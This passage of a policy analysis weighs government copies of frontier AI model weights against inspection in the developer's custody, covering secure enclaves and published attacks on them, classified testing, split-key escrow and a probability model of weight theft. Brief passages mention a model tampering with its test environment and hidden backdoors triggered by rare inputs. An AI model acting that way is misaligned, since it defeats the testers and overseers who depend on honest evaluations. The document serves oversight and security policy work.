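Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might even make such exercises safer, because if a model tampered with its test environment, the attestation would no longer match and the machine would stop. Present-day enclaves may not provide this protection. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a study for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) points out that the measurements describe the software at launch, so a model that later found a flaw in the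 operating system could change files without changing the measurements.

### What an enclave cost in one experiment

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) independently measured enclave costs in a smaller experiment. The paper presents a way to publish test results that outsiders can check. The auditor and the developer each verify an enclave and send it their encrypted material. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the tests or the model from interfering with the rest of the machine. It then publishes the result with a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A further step would let users check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

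A prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no AI chip, so an ordinary processor did all the computation. It used Llama 3.1 8B, with each weight stored in four bits instead of sixteen so that the model would fit. The prototype was tested with 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks, for general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, and the runs were repeated on three machines without enclaves.

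| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, AI chip, 16-bit weights | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower. It cost roughly twice as much because Amazon's system needs a larger machine, part of which must stay outside the enclave. The lack of an AI chip mattered far more. At 1.84 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about nine minutes.

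By the prices Schnabl and colleagues report, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on an AI chip. Their summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the four-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12).

The enclave does not seem to have lowered the general-knowledge score, since the compressed model scored about as low on the ordinary processors. The more likely causes are the compression and a difference in how much text the model could process at once. A government should be wary of any enclave that accepts only a compressed model, because a low score on dangerous knowledge could be a side effect of the compression.

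Schnabl and colleagues expect protected AI chips to cut the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. That is far more than NVIDIA's 5 per cent, and neither figure was measured on a frontier model. Even the higher figure would be affordable for a few thousand test questions, but it could become a burden for agent tests that run for days.

### Published attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. They could also use the stolen attestation keys to undermine NVIDIA's protected mode and run AI workloads without enclave protection. Two attacks published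 weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on machines with an older type of memory.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine, SecurityWeek noted. That rules out most hackers, but not the machine's owner, a data-centre employee or a spy hired as one. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. Gloria Z explains that the makers of this hardware were mainly concerned with software attacks, such as those by a system administrator with full control of the operating system. Data centres have to rely on locked cages and security cameras to prevent physical attacks.

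Google's pilot used Intel's enclave technology and an NVIDIA H100 about nine months after *TEE.fail* appeared. The secrecy of AVERI's questions therefore depended on the guards at Google's data centre as well as on the cryptography, though this doesn't mean that anyone compromised the pilot.

Other attacks need only software. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2023 attack that got past AMD's protection against tampering and a 2024 technique, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights. In February 2025, Google found a flaw that allowed malicious firmware to load on AMD processors. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, so both sides have to check the version numbers in the attestation and refuse any machine that is out of date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a developer retires a faulty enclave program without revoking its right to the decryption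 key, a thief can restart the program and exploit the known flaw.

An attestation can also be genuine but incomplete, which Gloria Z considers perhaps the most likely way for an enclave to fail. If the program reads a setting from a file the hash doesn't cover, the operator can change the program's behaviour without changing the hash. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave system for private AI, it stressed that such gaps are a source of vulnerabilities. The remedy is careful review, which is cheaper than new hardware but requires skilled people whom governments struggle to hire.

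### Who is exposed depends on who hosts the machine

The cheapest known attack requires access to the machine, so the enclave's location determines who could carry it out and what they would gain.

A developer that hosts the machine would learn nothing about the weights by breaking the enclave, because it already has them. An intruder in its data centre might steal them, but the developer's other copies face the same risk. The government's tests are much more exposed, because a developer that broke the enclave could read them. It could also use a stolen attestation key to vouch for software that isn't running. The government would then receive a genuine-looking report, send its tests to an unprotected computer, and get back whatever scores the developer chose.

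A broken enclave that officials trusted would leave the government worse off in one respect than an ordinary in-custody inspection, because officials would send in the highly sensitive tests that inspectors withhold when they know the developer can see their work. This kind of fraud seems unlikely, since a large American company would run a serious legal risk by forging an attestation for its own government and several of its engineers would have to keep quiet about it. However, a developer that only wanted to see the tests would have less to hide.

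If the government hosts the machine, the government's tests are safe but the developer's weights are at risk. An agency could keep the machine indefinitely and examine it in a well-equipped laboratory. The enclave's guarantee also assumes that the host and the chip's manufacturer do not collude, and the agency might have influence over the manufacturer, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. A disloyal employee or contractor could attack the machine without the agency's knowledge. Somebody could also store the encrypted weights as they arrived and wait for a way to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise this danger for stolen encrypted weights in general.

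An enclave in a government building is therefore a safer version of a government copy, but it doesn't let the developer keep custody. It protects the weights against carelessness, because an official can't accidentally leave a readable copy on an unsecured server if the agency never has one. Current chips offer much less protection against a foreign intelligence service with someone inside the building.

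A leak of the weights would usually be worse than a leak of the test questions, because AVERI or a government institute can write new questions in a few months, but nobody can recall leaked weights. For most tests, this favours putting the enclave on the developer's premises and accepting some risk to the questions. Classified tests are the exception, because a leaked description of a weakness in a power company's network can do lasting harm. An agency might reasonably keep these few tests off any machine that the developer hosts.

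A third company could host the machine so that neither side has physical access. But the three big cloud companies that sell enclaves, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all develop AI models. The government might accept any of them as the host for a rival's model, but the rival could well object. A host with no AI business, like the neutral hosts Bau envisions for remote research, would suit both sides better if it could afford the chips.

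The machine could also stay in the developer's building, with both sides sharing control of the room through a locked cage, seals and cameras that each can check. This would guard against the physical attacks that Intel and AMD do not plan to fix. It would also make the enclave less convenient, because the government would again have to send people.

Using chips from two manufacturers would make a false score harder to forge but a leak more likely. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of enclave, so that a cheat would have to break all of them to forge matching results. However, each machine would hold the weights and the questions, so breaking just one could leak both. The extra machines make sense when the government's main worry is a false score, but they are a poor idea when the questions are classified or the machines stand in a government building.

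## The case for a government copy, need by need

The best argument for a government copy of the weights is that officials would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, honesty, solvency or computers. An inspector at the developer's premises can work only while the developer keeps the model and runs the servers. A government with its own copy can start a test without asking, change it halfway through, and repeat it three years later.

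Voluntary access can end, as AISI found when Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. In a lawsuit over Anthropic's military work, government lawyers wrote in March 2026 that the Defense Department "is not required to tolerate the risk" of a supplier endangering critical systems during a war, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). They were concerned that a company that disapproved of an operation might switch off or alter its model.

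A copy would also let officials rerun the company's safety tests and compare the results with those the company reported. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors would have no particular reason to keep a server running for inspectors, but the government's copy would still work. Officials could also use all the computing power the government owned. Venado, a supercomputer at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, has 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an AI accelerator, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). It could easily hold a model the size of Kimi K3.

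Testing methods also improve. With a government copy, someone who invents a better test for hidden abilities in 2028 could apply it to a model from 2026, even if the developer had deleted the original.

This independence has limits, because besides the weights, officials would need the program that runs the model and engineers who understand it. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, lists the "interface engine or other implementation" alongside the weights, presumably for this reason. A resentful company could hand over everything on the list and still delay answering officials' questions.

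### Supporters and critics of S. 2938

The bill's sponsors have argued for government testing much more than for government possession. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley calls for "common-sense testing and oversight", and Blumenthal wants a federal body to scrutinise models for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for creating guardrails and accountability. Inspectors could meet all of these aims while working in the developer's building.

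*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post supporting the bill, comes closer to making a case for a government copy of the weights. Its author wants developers to disclose practically everything about a system before deployment, including the weights, so that the government knows what companies are building. The author would extend this duty to training and internal use, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone sells it. This is a good argument for early and deep access, but it supports a copy only if officials could not learn the same things through inspection, which the author does not claim.

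Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The libertarian magazine Reason quotes him in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* and adds that compliance would take time and money that companies could spend on keeping America's lead. Ball objects to the government's power to hold up a release. His objection would also apply to a bill that sent inspectors to the developer's office, so dropping the demand for weights would not answer it.

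Another clause in the U.S. Congress text bears more directly on custody. It requires the Energy Department to develop options for oversight "including potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely, which Reason finds ominous. A takeover would certainly be easier if the department already had the weights of every large American model. Whether that is a reason to oppose the demand for weights or to support it depends on whether one thinks the state may someday need to take control.

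The bill also provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The department would have to use its existing budget to guard files that foreign intelligence services would badly want.

Neither side has said much about which tasks require possession of the weights. The answer varies a good deal from task to task.

### Dangerous capabilities before release

The main argument for a copy here is time. Developers have given outside testers between a few days and about three weeks, while a government with the weights could start when it liked and run tests around the clock.

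A developer keeps changing a model until shortly before release. Officials with a copy of an early version would need a new copy, possibly of a terabyte or more, each time the developer retrained it. They would also lack part of the product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: the model's training, separate software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy. Only the first is in the weights, so testing a copy of them would show what a thief could do with the model but not what a customer could do with the product.

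In-custody inspection serves this need better than a government copy, because inspectors can test the final version with its filters on and off. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations suggest that routine testing can be done without forcing developers to hand over their weights. Inspectors still need enough time and computing power, which a law could guarantee without moving the weights.

### Tests that use classified material

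To find out whether a model can reveal secrets about nuclear weapons, someone who knows those secrets has to question it, and the questions and answers may be classified. The test therefore requires either bringing the model into a classified environment or taking the secrets out of one.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, has been testing Anthropic's models since April 2024, beginning with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude "in a secure environment". Neither account identifies who ran that environment or who controlled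 the weights in it. The testing is good evidence that a company will let its model into a classified setting, but not that the government needed custody of the weights.

NNSA then shared some of what the testers had learned by drawing up a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons rather than, say, reactors or medicine, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. To test it, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples NNSA supplied. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic it made mistakes, such as flagging conversations about news from the Middle East.

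Questions with the secrets taken out work well for building a filter. They are less useful for measuring a model's knowledge, because they can't be used to test whether it has learned the secrets.

A developer could host such tests itself if it had a site approved for classified material. The District Court notes that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting. That clearance makes a company eligible for classified work, but the company needs further approval to store classified material on its own premises. A smaller developer would probably have neither the clearance nor the approval. Another option is a classified cloud, such as the one NNSA opened with Amazon in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026). It was the first cloud with enterprise authorisation to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category for nuclear weapons information. A developer might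 load its model there and keep control of who could open the file.

For classified testing, the weights have to be inside a classified environment while the test runs, which ordinary in-custody inspection often lacks. The government does not have to keep the weights afterwards.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

Che and colleagues needed at most 128 examples to restore dangerous knowledge in a small model. A hostile state that had stolen a frontier model could spend months doing the same with unpublished weapons data. An agency that wants to know the worst outcome has to imitate that effort. A developer may not want to lend it thousands of chips or help make the most dangerous version of its product.

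A fine-tuning service on the developer's servers is enough when the government is training on unclassified data, provided it has a legal right to sufficient computing power. The service is not enough for classified data, partly because the developer could read the training examples. Training could also put classified information into the weights, so the developer could not simply take the altered model back, even though almost everything in it came from the developer's original model.

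A standard technique could separate the two parts. In low-rank adaptation, the original table of weights *W* stays fixed, and the training adjusts two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, whose product the program adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Suppose *W* has 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, about 51 million weights in all. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 229,376 numbers, less than half a per cent as many as *W*. After a test in a classified room, the agency could keep *A* and *B*, which are of little use without *W*, and the developer's staff could destroy the room's copy of *W*. But a small adjustment may bring out less of what the model can do than full retraining would, so the result could understate the worst case.

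The agency therefore needs temporary use of the weights in a classified facility, and permission to alter them. With a permanent copy, it wouldn't have to arrange both again for each test, but it would be storing a very dangerous variant of the model.

### Hidden goals and backdoors

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a memo to justify labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. He warned that if the department used Claude, it would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

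At the time, Claude was running on the department's systems. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was on those systems. The government's lawyers then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere with a running model and argued instead that it might supply a sabotaged update. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful, partly because the government had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

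Having the model on its own systems protected the Pentagon from remote tampering, but officials could not learn from this what the model might do on its own. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real work and comparing the answers with earlier results and with human responses. These tests should catch a general decline in quality, but a backdoor triggered by a rare password is much harder to find this way.

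Holding a copy of the weights gives an agency two advantages. It can keep its detection methods secret from the company it suspects, and it can compute a hash of the file to confirm that the model it tested is the one it is running. The hash check helps only with models the government runs itself, because the agency can't use a hash of its own file to verify what the developer's servers are running for the public.

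The greater obstacle is that nobody yet has reliable methods for detecting hidden goals. AISI's blue team did badly even with access to the weights, and the teams that succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game also had the training data. A government worried about hidden goals might do better to demand access to the training data and records than a copy of the weights. It can examine the data, records and weights while they stay in the developer's custody.

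### After an incident or a theft

If a model helps someone commit a serious crime, investigators will want to give the same version the same inputs and see what it does. But that version may no longer be available, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI. A government copy made before the incident would solve this. A legal duty to preserve every released model for some years and reactivate it for investigators would also solve it, without any file leaving the company.

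Another need is identifying stolen weights. Suppose an intelligence agency finds a large file on a foreign server and suspects it came from an American developer. The developer can deposit hashes of its weights with the government in advance at no risk, and if the thief has not changed the file, its hash will match the original's.

Fine-tuning a stolen model changes its hash but moves most of the weights only slightly. The developer could deposit a random sample of *n* weights and their positions in the file. The agency would calculate the correlation between the sample and the numbers at the same positions in the suspect file. A lightly altered copy should have a correlation close to 1. For a model trained independently, the correlation should be close to zero, typically within a few multiples of 1/√*n*, which is 0.001 for a million weights. At two bytes each, a million weights take up two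 megabytes, roughly a millionth of Kimi K3's file.

A thief could keep the sample from matching by rearranging the model's neurons, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. The agency would then need to compare whole tables of weights. It might not want to send the suspect file to the developer, since the file could reveal how American spies obtained it. The agency would therefore have a real but narrow need for a full set of weights in a classified place. If the stolen model were reachable only through a foreign company's query service, a copy of the original would help only in comparing its answers with the service's.

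### Use on classified networks

An agency that wants to use a model on classified data needs the model on its side of the barrier, because many classified networks have no connection to the outside world. Here a visit to the developer is no substitute. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

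The clearest case of weights physically entering a government site is at Los Alamos. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on the lab's Venado supercomputer. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory confirmed that by August the model was running on a classified network for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

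A set of OpenAI's weights sits on a government-owned machine at a laboratory run by a contractor. The laboratory's announcement describes the purpose as scientific research and does not state whether its staff can copy, alter or even open the file. The government has a physical copy, but perhaps not the access an inspector would need.

The developer had less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or to a main contractor, and its role in the deployment ended there. It could not read the prompts or see the risk scores that a monitoring program recorded, and it could limit the department's use of Claude only by contract. The District Court treats these facts as undisputed. The department, its contractors and their cloud suppliers therefore held the deployed weights.

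OpenAI negotiated different terms at the end of February 2026. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only" deployment in classified environments, with safety software that OpenAI runs and can update. The company does not supply models without safety training or put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. OpenAI staff with security clearances take part, and the company can end the contract if the department breaks its terms. OpenAI does not say whose cloud it is or who can access the weight files. It has more control than Anthropic had, since it can watch for violations, but running the safety software does not prove that it has custody of the weights.

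The customer may dislike that control. Records obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). An agency that reaches the model through the developer's safety software has to negotiate for fewer refusals, but it could reduce them itself if it had the weights and the right to retrain them.

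Operational copies are of little use for inspection because test results from one version may not hold for another. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, differs from the public one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service.

A licence to use a model also does not necessarily include the right to modify it, so an agency could have a complete set of weights in its own data centre and no contractual right to fine-tune them. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, with or without their help. In August 2025, the Pentagon issued guidance on negotiating for such rights.

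### If the company fails or refuses

The Pentagon has long worried about depending on the original makers of its weapons. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the Army and Air Force had trouble changing their maintenance plans for some weapons, including the F-22 fighter, because they lacked rights to the technical data. Something similar could happen with AI. The head of high-performance computing at Los Alamos told Vox that he was surprised by how fast people came to depend on the new model.

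In the dispute with Anthropic, however, the sudden withdrawal that officials feared did not happen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government itself ordered agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work elsewhere.

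The government can interrupt inspection too. After the president's order in February, NNSA told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. A court suspended the president's order a month later. Holding a copy does not guarantee continuous testing, because the agency can be ordered to stop using it.

One case is thin evidence, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Its position would have been weaker if Claude had been the only model that could do the work. Contract law helps somewhat, because many federal contracts include a clause, which Trope quotes, requiring a contractor to "proceed diligently" while a dispute is pending. But no clause can make a bankrupt company perform, and a willing company can still leave when its contract ends. Google continued its image-recognition contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven over its employees'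 protests, then declined to seek the next one.

A model that already runs on government systems will keep running if its developer disappears, but it will not improve. Claude models, for example, don't update like ordinary software, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one. Unlike inspection in the developer's custody, a government copy therefore gives the government time to find another supplier, perhaps a year or two before the model is badly out of date.

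### Restricting a dangerous model

If inspectors conclude that a model is too dangerous to run, a government copy doesn't stop the developer from running its own. The weights can be in a vault in New Mexico and on ten thousand servers in Virginia at the same time. Restricting the model requires a legal order against the developer and some means of checking that the servers have stopped running it.

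A copy might help officials gather evidence for such an order, particularly if the developer had stopped cooperating, but inspectors could usually collect that evidence beforehand, while the weights were in the developer's custody. Having a copy would give the government control of the model only if it took all the developer's copies or took over the company, which is closer to nationalisation than to inspection. Even then, it could not reach copies that had already leaked.

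### Options between a visit and a copy

Several of these needs call for having the weights in a classified facility, or for a guarantee that they will still be available later. Both are possible without giving the government unrestricted possession.

The simplest option is to get security clearances for some of the developer's staff. They can bring the model to a classified site, fix it when it breaks and watch what leaves the room. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon provides for cleared engineers on the government's side of the barrier and cleared safety researchers to support them. But the government grants the clearances and can revoke them, possibly in the middle of a dispute. Cleared staff also can't tell their colleagues what they have seen, which protects the tests but makes it harder for the company to fix faults the tests reveal.

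Those employees could also run a secure enclave inside the classified facility. The agency would control the building and the network, while the developer's staff would control a locked set of machines. They would bring in the weights on encrypted drives and load them, and the agency's testers would work from terminals with agreed permissions. Equipment that has handled secrets normally has to stay behind, so at the end the staff would destroy the decryption key and leave the unreadable drives. The agency could still break into the machines, since they are in its building, but it would also have to attack the chips if the machines had hardware enclaves.

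To give the government continued access, the developer could put an encrypted copy of the weights in escrow and split the key among several parties. Software companies have long used escrow to reassure customers, who receive a program's source code if its maker goes out of business. With model weights, the developer may also want to keep the government out, so no single party should be able to open the copy alone.

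The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The developer treats the key as a number *k*, picks a random number *a*, and computes three shares from the line

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *ax*,

keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. The shares are *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). In a toy example with the prime 17, a key of 5 and *a* = 3, they are 8, 11 and 14. Anyone with the first two can subtract to find that *a* = 3, and then that the key is 8 − 3 = 5. Someone with only the 8 learns nothing, because every possible key from 0 to 16 fits some value of *a*. A real key would be a number about 77 digits long.

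The developer could keep one share of the key, give one to the agency and give the third to a court. The developer and the agency could open the deposit by agreement. If the developer went out of business or refused, the agency would have to persuade the court to provide its share. A thief would need the encrypted file and two of the shares.

Escrow has practical weaknesses. The agency must be sure that the deposit contains the right weights, so someone has to open it occasionally in a controlled setting to check. The deposit must also include the software that runs the model, and it needs a new copy of the weights whenever the developer releases a new version. Once two parties have opened it, the agency may have a full copy that the court can't take back. Escrow also doesn't help with routine testing, which requires weights that someone can run. It works for preserving a version for investigators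 and providing a backup to agencies that rely on the model.

The table compares these options with ordinary inspection and a government copy. The enclave column assumes that the developer's cleared staff run it.

| Need | In-custody inspection | Developer-run enclave in a classified facility | Split-key escrow | Government copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, with enough time and computing power | Yes, but slower to set up | No | Yes, though the filters are separate |
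| Classified tests | Only at a site approved for secrets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Yes, with unclassified data | Yes, if the altered weights stay inside | No | Yes, if the government has the right to alter the model |
| Hidden goals or backdoors | Partly; the developer may see the methods | Partly | No | Partly; the methods stay secret but are unreliable |
| Incidents and stolen weights | Mostly, if the developer must preserve old models | Yes, while the developer cooperates | Yes, once two parties open the deposit | Yes |
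| Use on classified networks | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access if the company fails or refuses | No | No | Yes, for the deposited version | Yes, for the version held |
| Restricting a dangerous model | Supplies evidence only | Supplies evidence only | No | Supplies evidence only |

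## How much attack surface inspection removes

A government copy of the weights meets some needs that inspection in the developer's custody cannot. Both enlarge the attack surface, so the security case for inspection depends on how much risk each adds.

### Nine ways to steal weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the standard catalogue of these risks. It describes 38 methods of attack in nine categories, based on interviews with more than 30 experts and a search for real attacks that had used each method. Only five of the 38 are specific to AI, and the rest could be used to steal any valuable file.

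The catalogue is old for this field, but later work still builds on it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its terminology from RAND, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework from weights to design secrets.

The table applies RAND's nine categories to both government copies and inspections, a comparison RAND did not make. The last column lists risks that exist either way.

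| Category | What a government copy adds | What in-custody inspection adds | What neither changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | A second set of machines to hack | The inspectors' code, and a server to receive it if they work remotely | Flaws in the developer's software |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Logins for agency staff and contractors | Temporary accounts for inspectors | Employees' logins |
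| Breaking the access controls | A second set of controls | Little on site; a gateway if remote | The developer's own controls |
| Going round the main defences | The copy itself, and any backups | Fine-tuned versions that someone forgets to delete | The developer's own stray copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | A second set of AI software | Deeper queries than customers can make | Customers who train imitations on the model's answers |
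| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | A second network, and the journey to it | Little on site; a connection to tap if remote | Signals that leak from the developer's machines |
| Physical access | A second building | Visitors near the machines | Break-ins at the developer's data centres |
| Supply chain | The agency's suppliers | Software libraries that the inspectors' code uses | Suppliers that both sides share |
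| Bribes, threats and spies | Everyone at the agency with access | A handful of inspectors | The developer's employees |

A copy of the weights adds attack surface in every row of the table, for as long as the copy exists. Inspection also adds attack surface in most rows, but the additions are usually smaller and end when the inspectors leave.

The fourth row contains the most direct warning about copies, because RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack method. Someone stole a laptop on which a Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Attackers found backups of user data that Uber kept in a less secure environment. Neither theft required defeating the defences around the main copy.

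RAND also defined five security levels by what each should stop: amateurs at SL1, professional hackers making a moderate effort at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most ordinary operations by leading state hackers at SL4, and most top-priority operations by the most capable states at SL5. At SL4, RAND would ban third parties from the weights and the protected area around them. Read literally, that rules out an on-site inspection as well as a government copy. RAND was advising companies rather than writing a law, and may not have had government inspectors in mind, but security this strict leaves little room for outside visitors.

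### A simple model of the risk

Suppose several sites hold the weights, and thieves have a chance *p*₁ of stealing them from the first site in a given year, *p*₂ from the second, and so on. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The percentages in this example are invented to show how the formula works. If a developer's only site has a 5 per cent chance of theft, a second copy at an equally secure government site raises the total risk to 9.75 per cent. If the government instead inspects the weights at the developer's site, and the inspection adds a 0.5 per cent chance of theft, the total risk is about 5.5 per cent.

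On these numbers, inspection avoids nine-tenths of the risk that a copy would add, because 0.5 is a tenth of 5. A different guess would change that fraction.

Some results do not depend on the guessed probabilities. An extra copy can't lower the chance of theft, because it multiplies the chance of escaping theft by (1 − *p*₂), which is at most 1. No real site is perfectly secure, so an extra copy always adds some risk.

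If the risk of theft is already *P*, adding a site with risk *q* increases it by (1 − *P*)*q*. When *P* is 5 per cent, the increase is 95 per cent of *q*, whether that 5 per cent comes from one data centre or from fifty. The fact that the developer already has dozens of copies is therefore a poor argument for giving the government one. That argument works only if theft is already likely, in which case the developer's security is the more urgent problem.

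The developer's security also doesn't affect whether a copy or an inspection is safer. The inspection is safer if its own risk is lower than the risk at the government site. If the chance of theft at the government site were 0.5 per cent instead of 5, the two would be equally safe.

### Shared weaknesses, time and further copies

In practice, the two sites' risks are linked, because sites often run the same software on the same chips and one flaw can open both. The SolarWinds attack, which spread through a supplier, affected Microsoft, Intel and Cisco as well as the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of being breached, which includes a 3 per cent chance of an attack that would open both, and the rest of the risk is independent. The chance that at least one site is breached is then about 7 per cent, compared with 9.75 per cent if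 the risks were fully independent, because some attackers who could steal the weights from the agency could have stolen them from the developer anyway. Other links increase the total risk. For example, if the agency stores passwords for the developer's systems, a break-in at the agency also raises the risk at the developer.

How long a copy exists matters at least as much. At a risk of 5 per cent a year, a copy kept for 30 days adds only 0.42 per cent, slightly less than the invented figure for an inspection. A government copy that officials delete completely after a month could therefore be about as safe as an inspection. But the developer would have trouble checking that no backup survived, and S. 2938 does not require deletion.

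An agency may also make further copies. If it keeps one and sends one each to a national laboratory and a contractor, the weights are held at four sites, including the developer's, and the yearly risk is 18.5 per cent.

| Arrangement (all inputs invented) | Risk over one year | Risk over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| With a government copy for 30 days each year | 5.4% | 15.3% |
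| With one inspection each year | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| With a lasting government copy, some weaknesses shared | 7.0% | 19.5% |
| With a lasting government copy, no weaknesses shared | 9.75% | 26.5% |
| With three lasting government copies, no weaknesses shared | 18.5% | 46.0% |

The three-year figures probably overstate the danger, because thieves lose interest in a model as newer ones overtake it.

No one seems to have measured how theft rates compare across developers, government sites and inspections. RAND asked its experts to score each attack method from 1 to 5 on how feasible it would be against an average technology company with basic defences. Those scores are opinions about single steps in an attack, so they can't supply the percentages in the formula. The known cases don't help much either. The one or two leaks RAND counted happened after companies shared copies with selected outsiders.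 That supports caution about copies, but those companies shared their weights far more casually than a classified programme would.

### Limits on what leaves the building

The cap on outgoing data that Bau suggests for remote access also works on site, and it is a strong reason to prefer inspection to handing over a copy. If the inspectors' systems can send out at most 10 megabytes a day, extracting a one-terabyte weights file would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A 30-day inspection could release at most 300 megabytes, or 0.03 per cent of the file.

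*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that the limit holds whatever the method of attack. It therefore works even if an inspector is a spy and the developer's code review fails. Such a limit protects a government copy much less, because the whole file has already left the developer's building. The agency can put a limit on its own machines, but the developer has to trust it to do so.

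A thief does not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight compressed to four bits, and that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous in some designs. A one-terabyte file with two bytes per weight would compress to 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is 62.5 gigabytes, which would still take 17 years to steal at 10 megabytes a day. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. Compression would save much less for Kimi K3, which already uses little more than half a byte per weight.

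The limit has to cover all accounts combined. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. An attacker who took over all 50 could remove 50 gigabytes a month, and would have the 62.5 gigabytes in about five weeks. Those quotas suit employees doing daily research, but inspectors who only need to take home scores and some transcripts can manage with far less.

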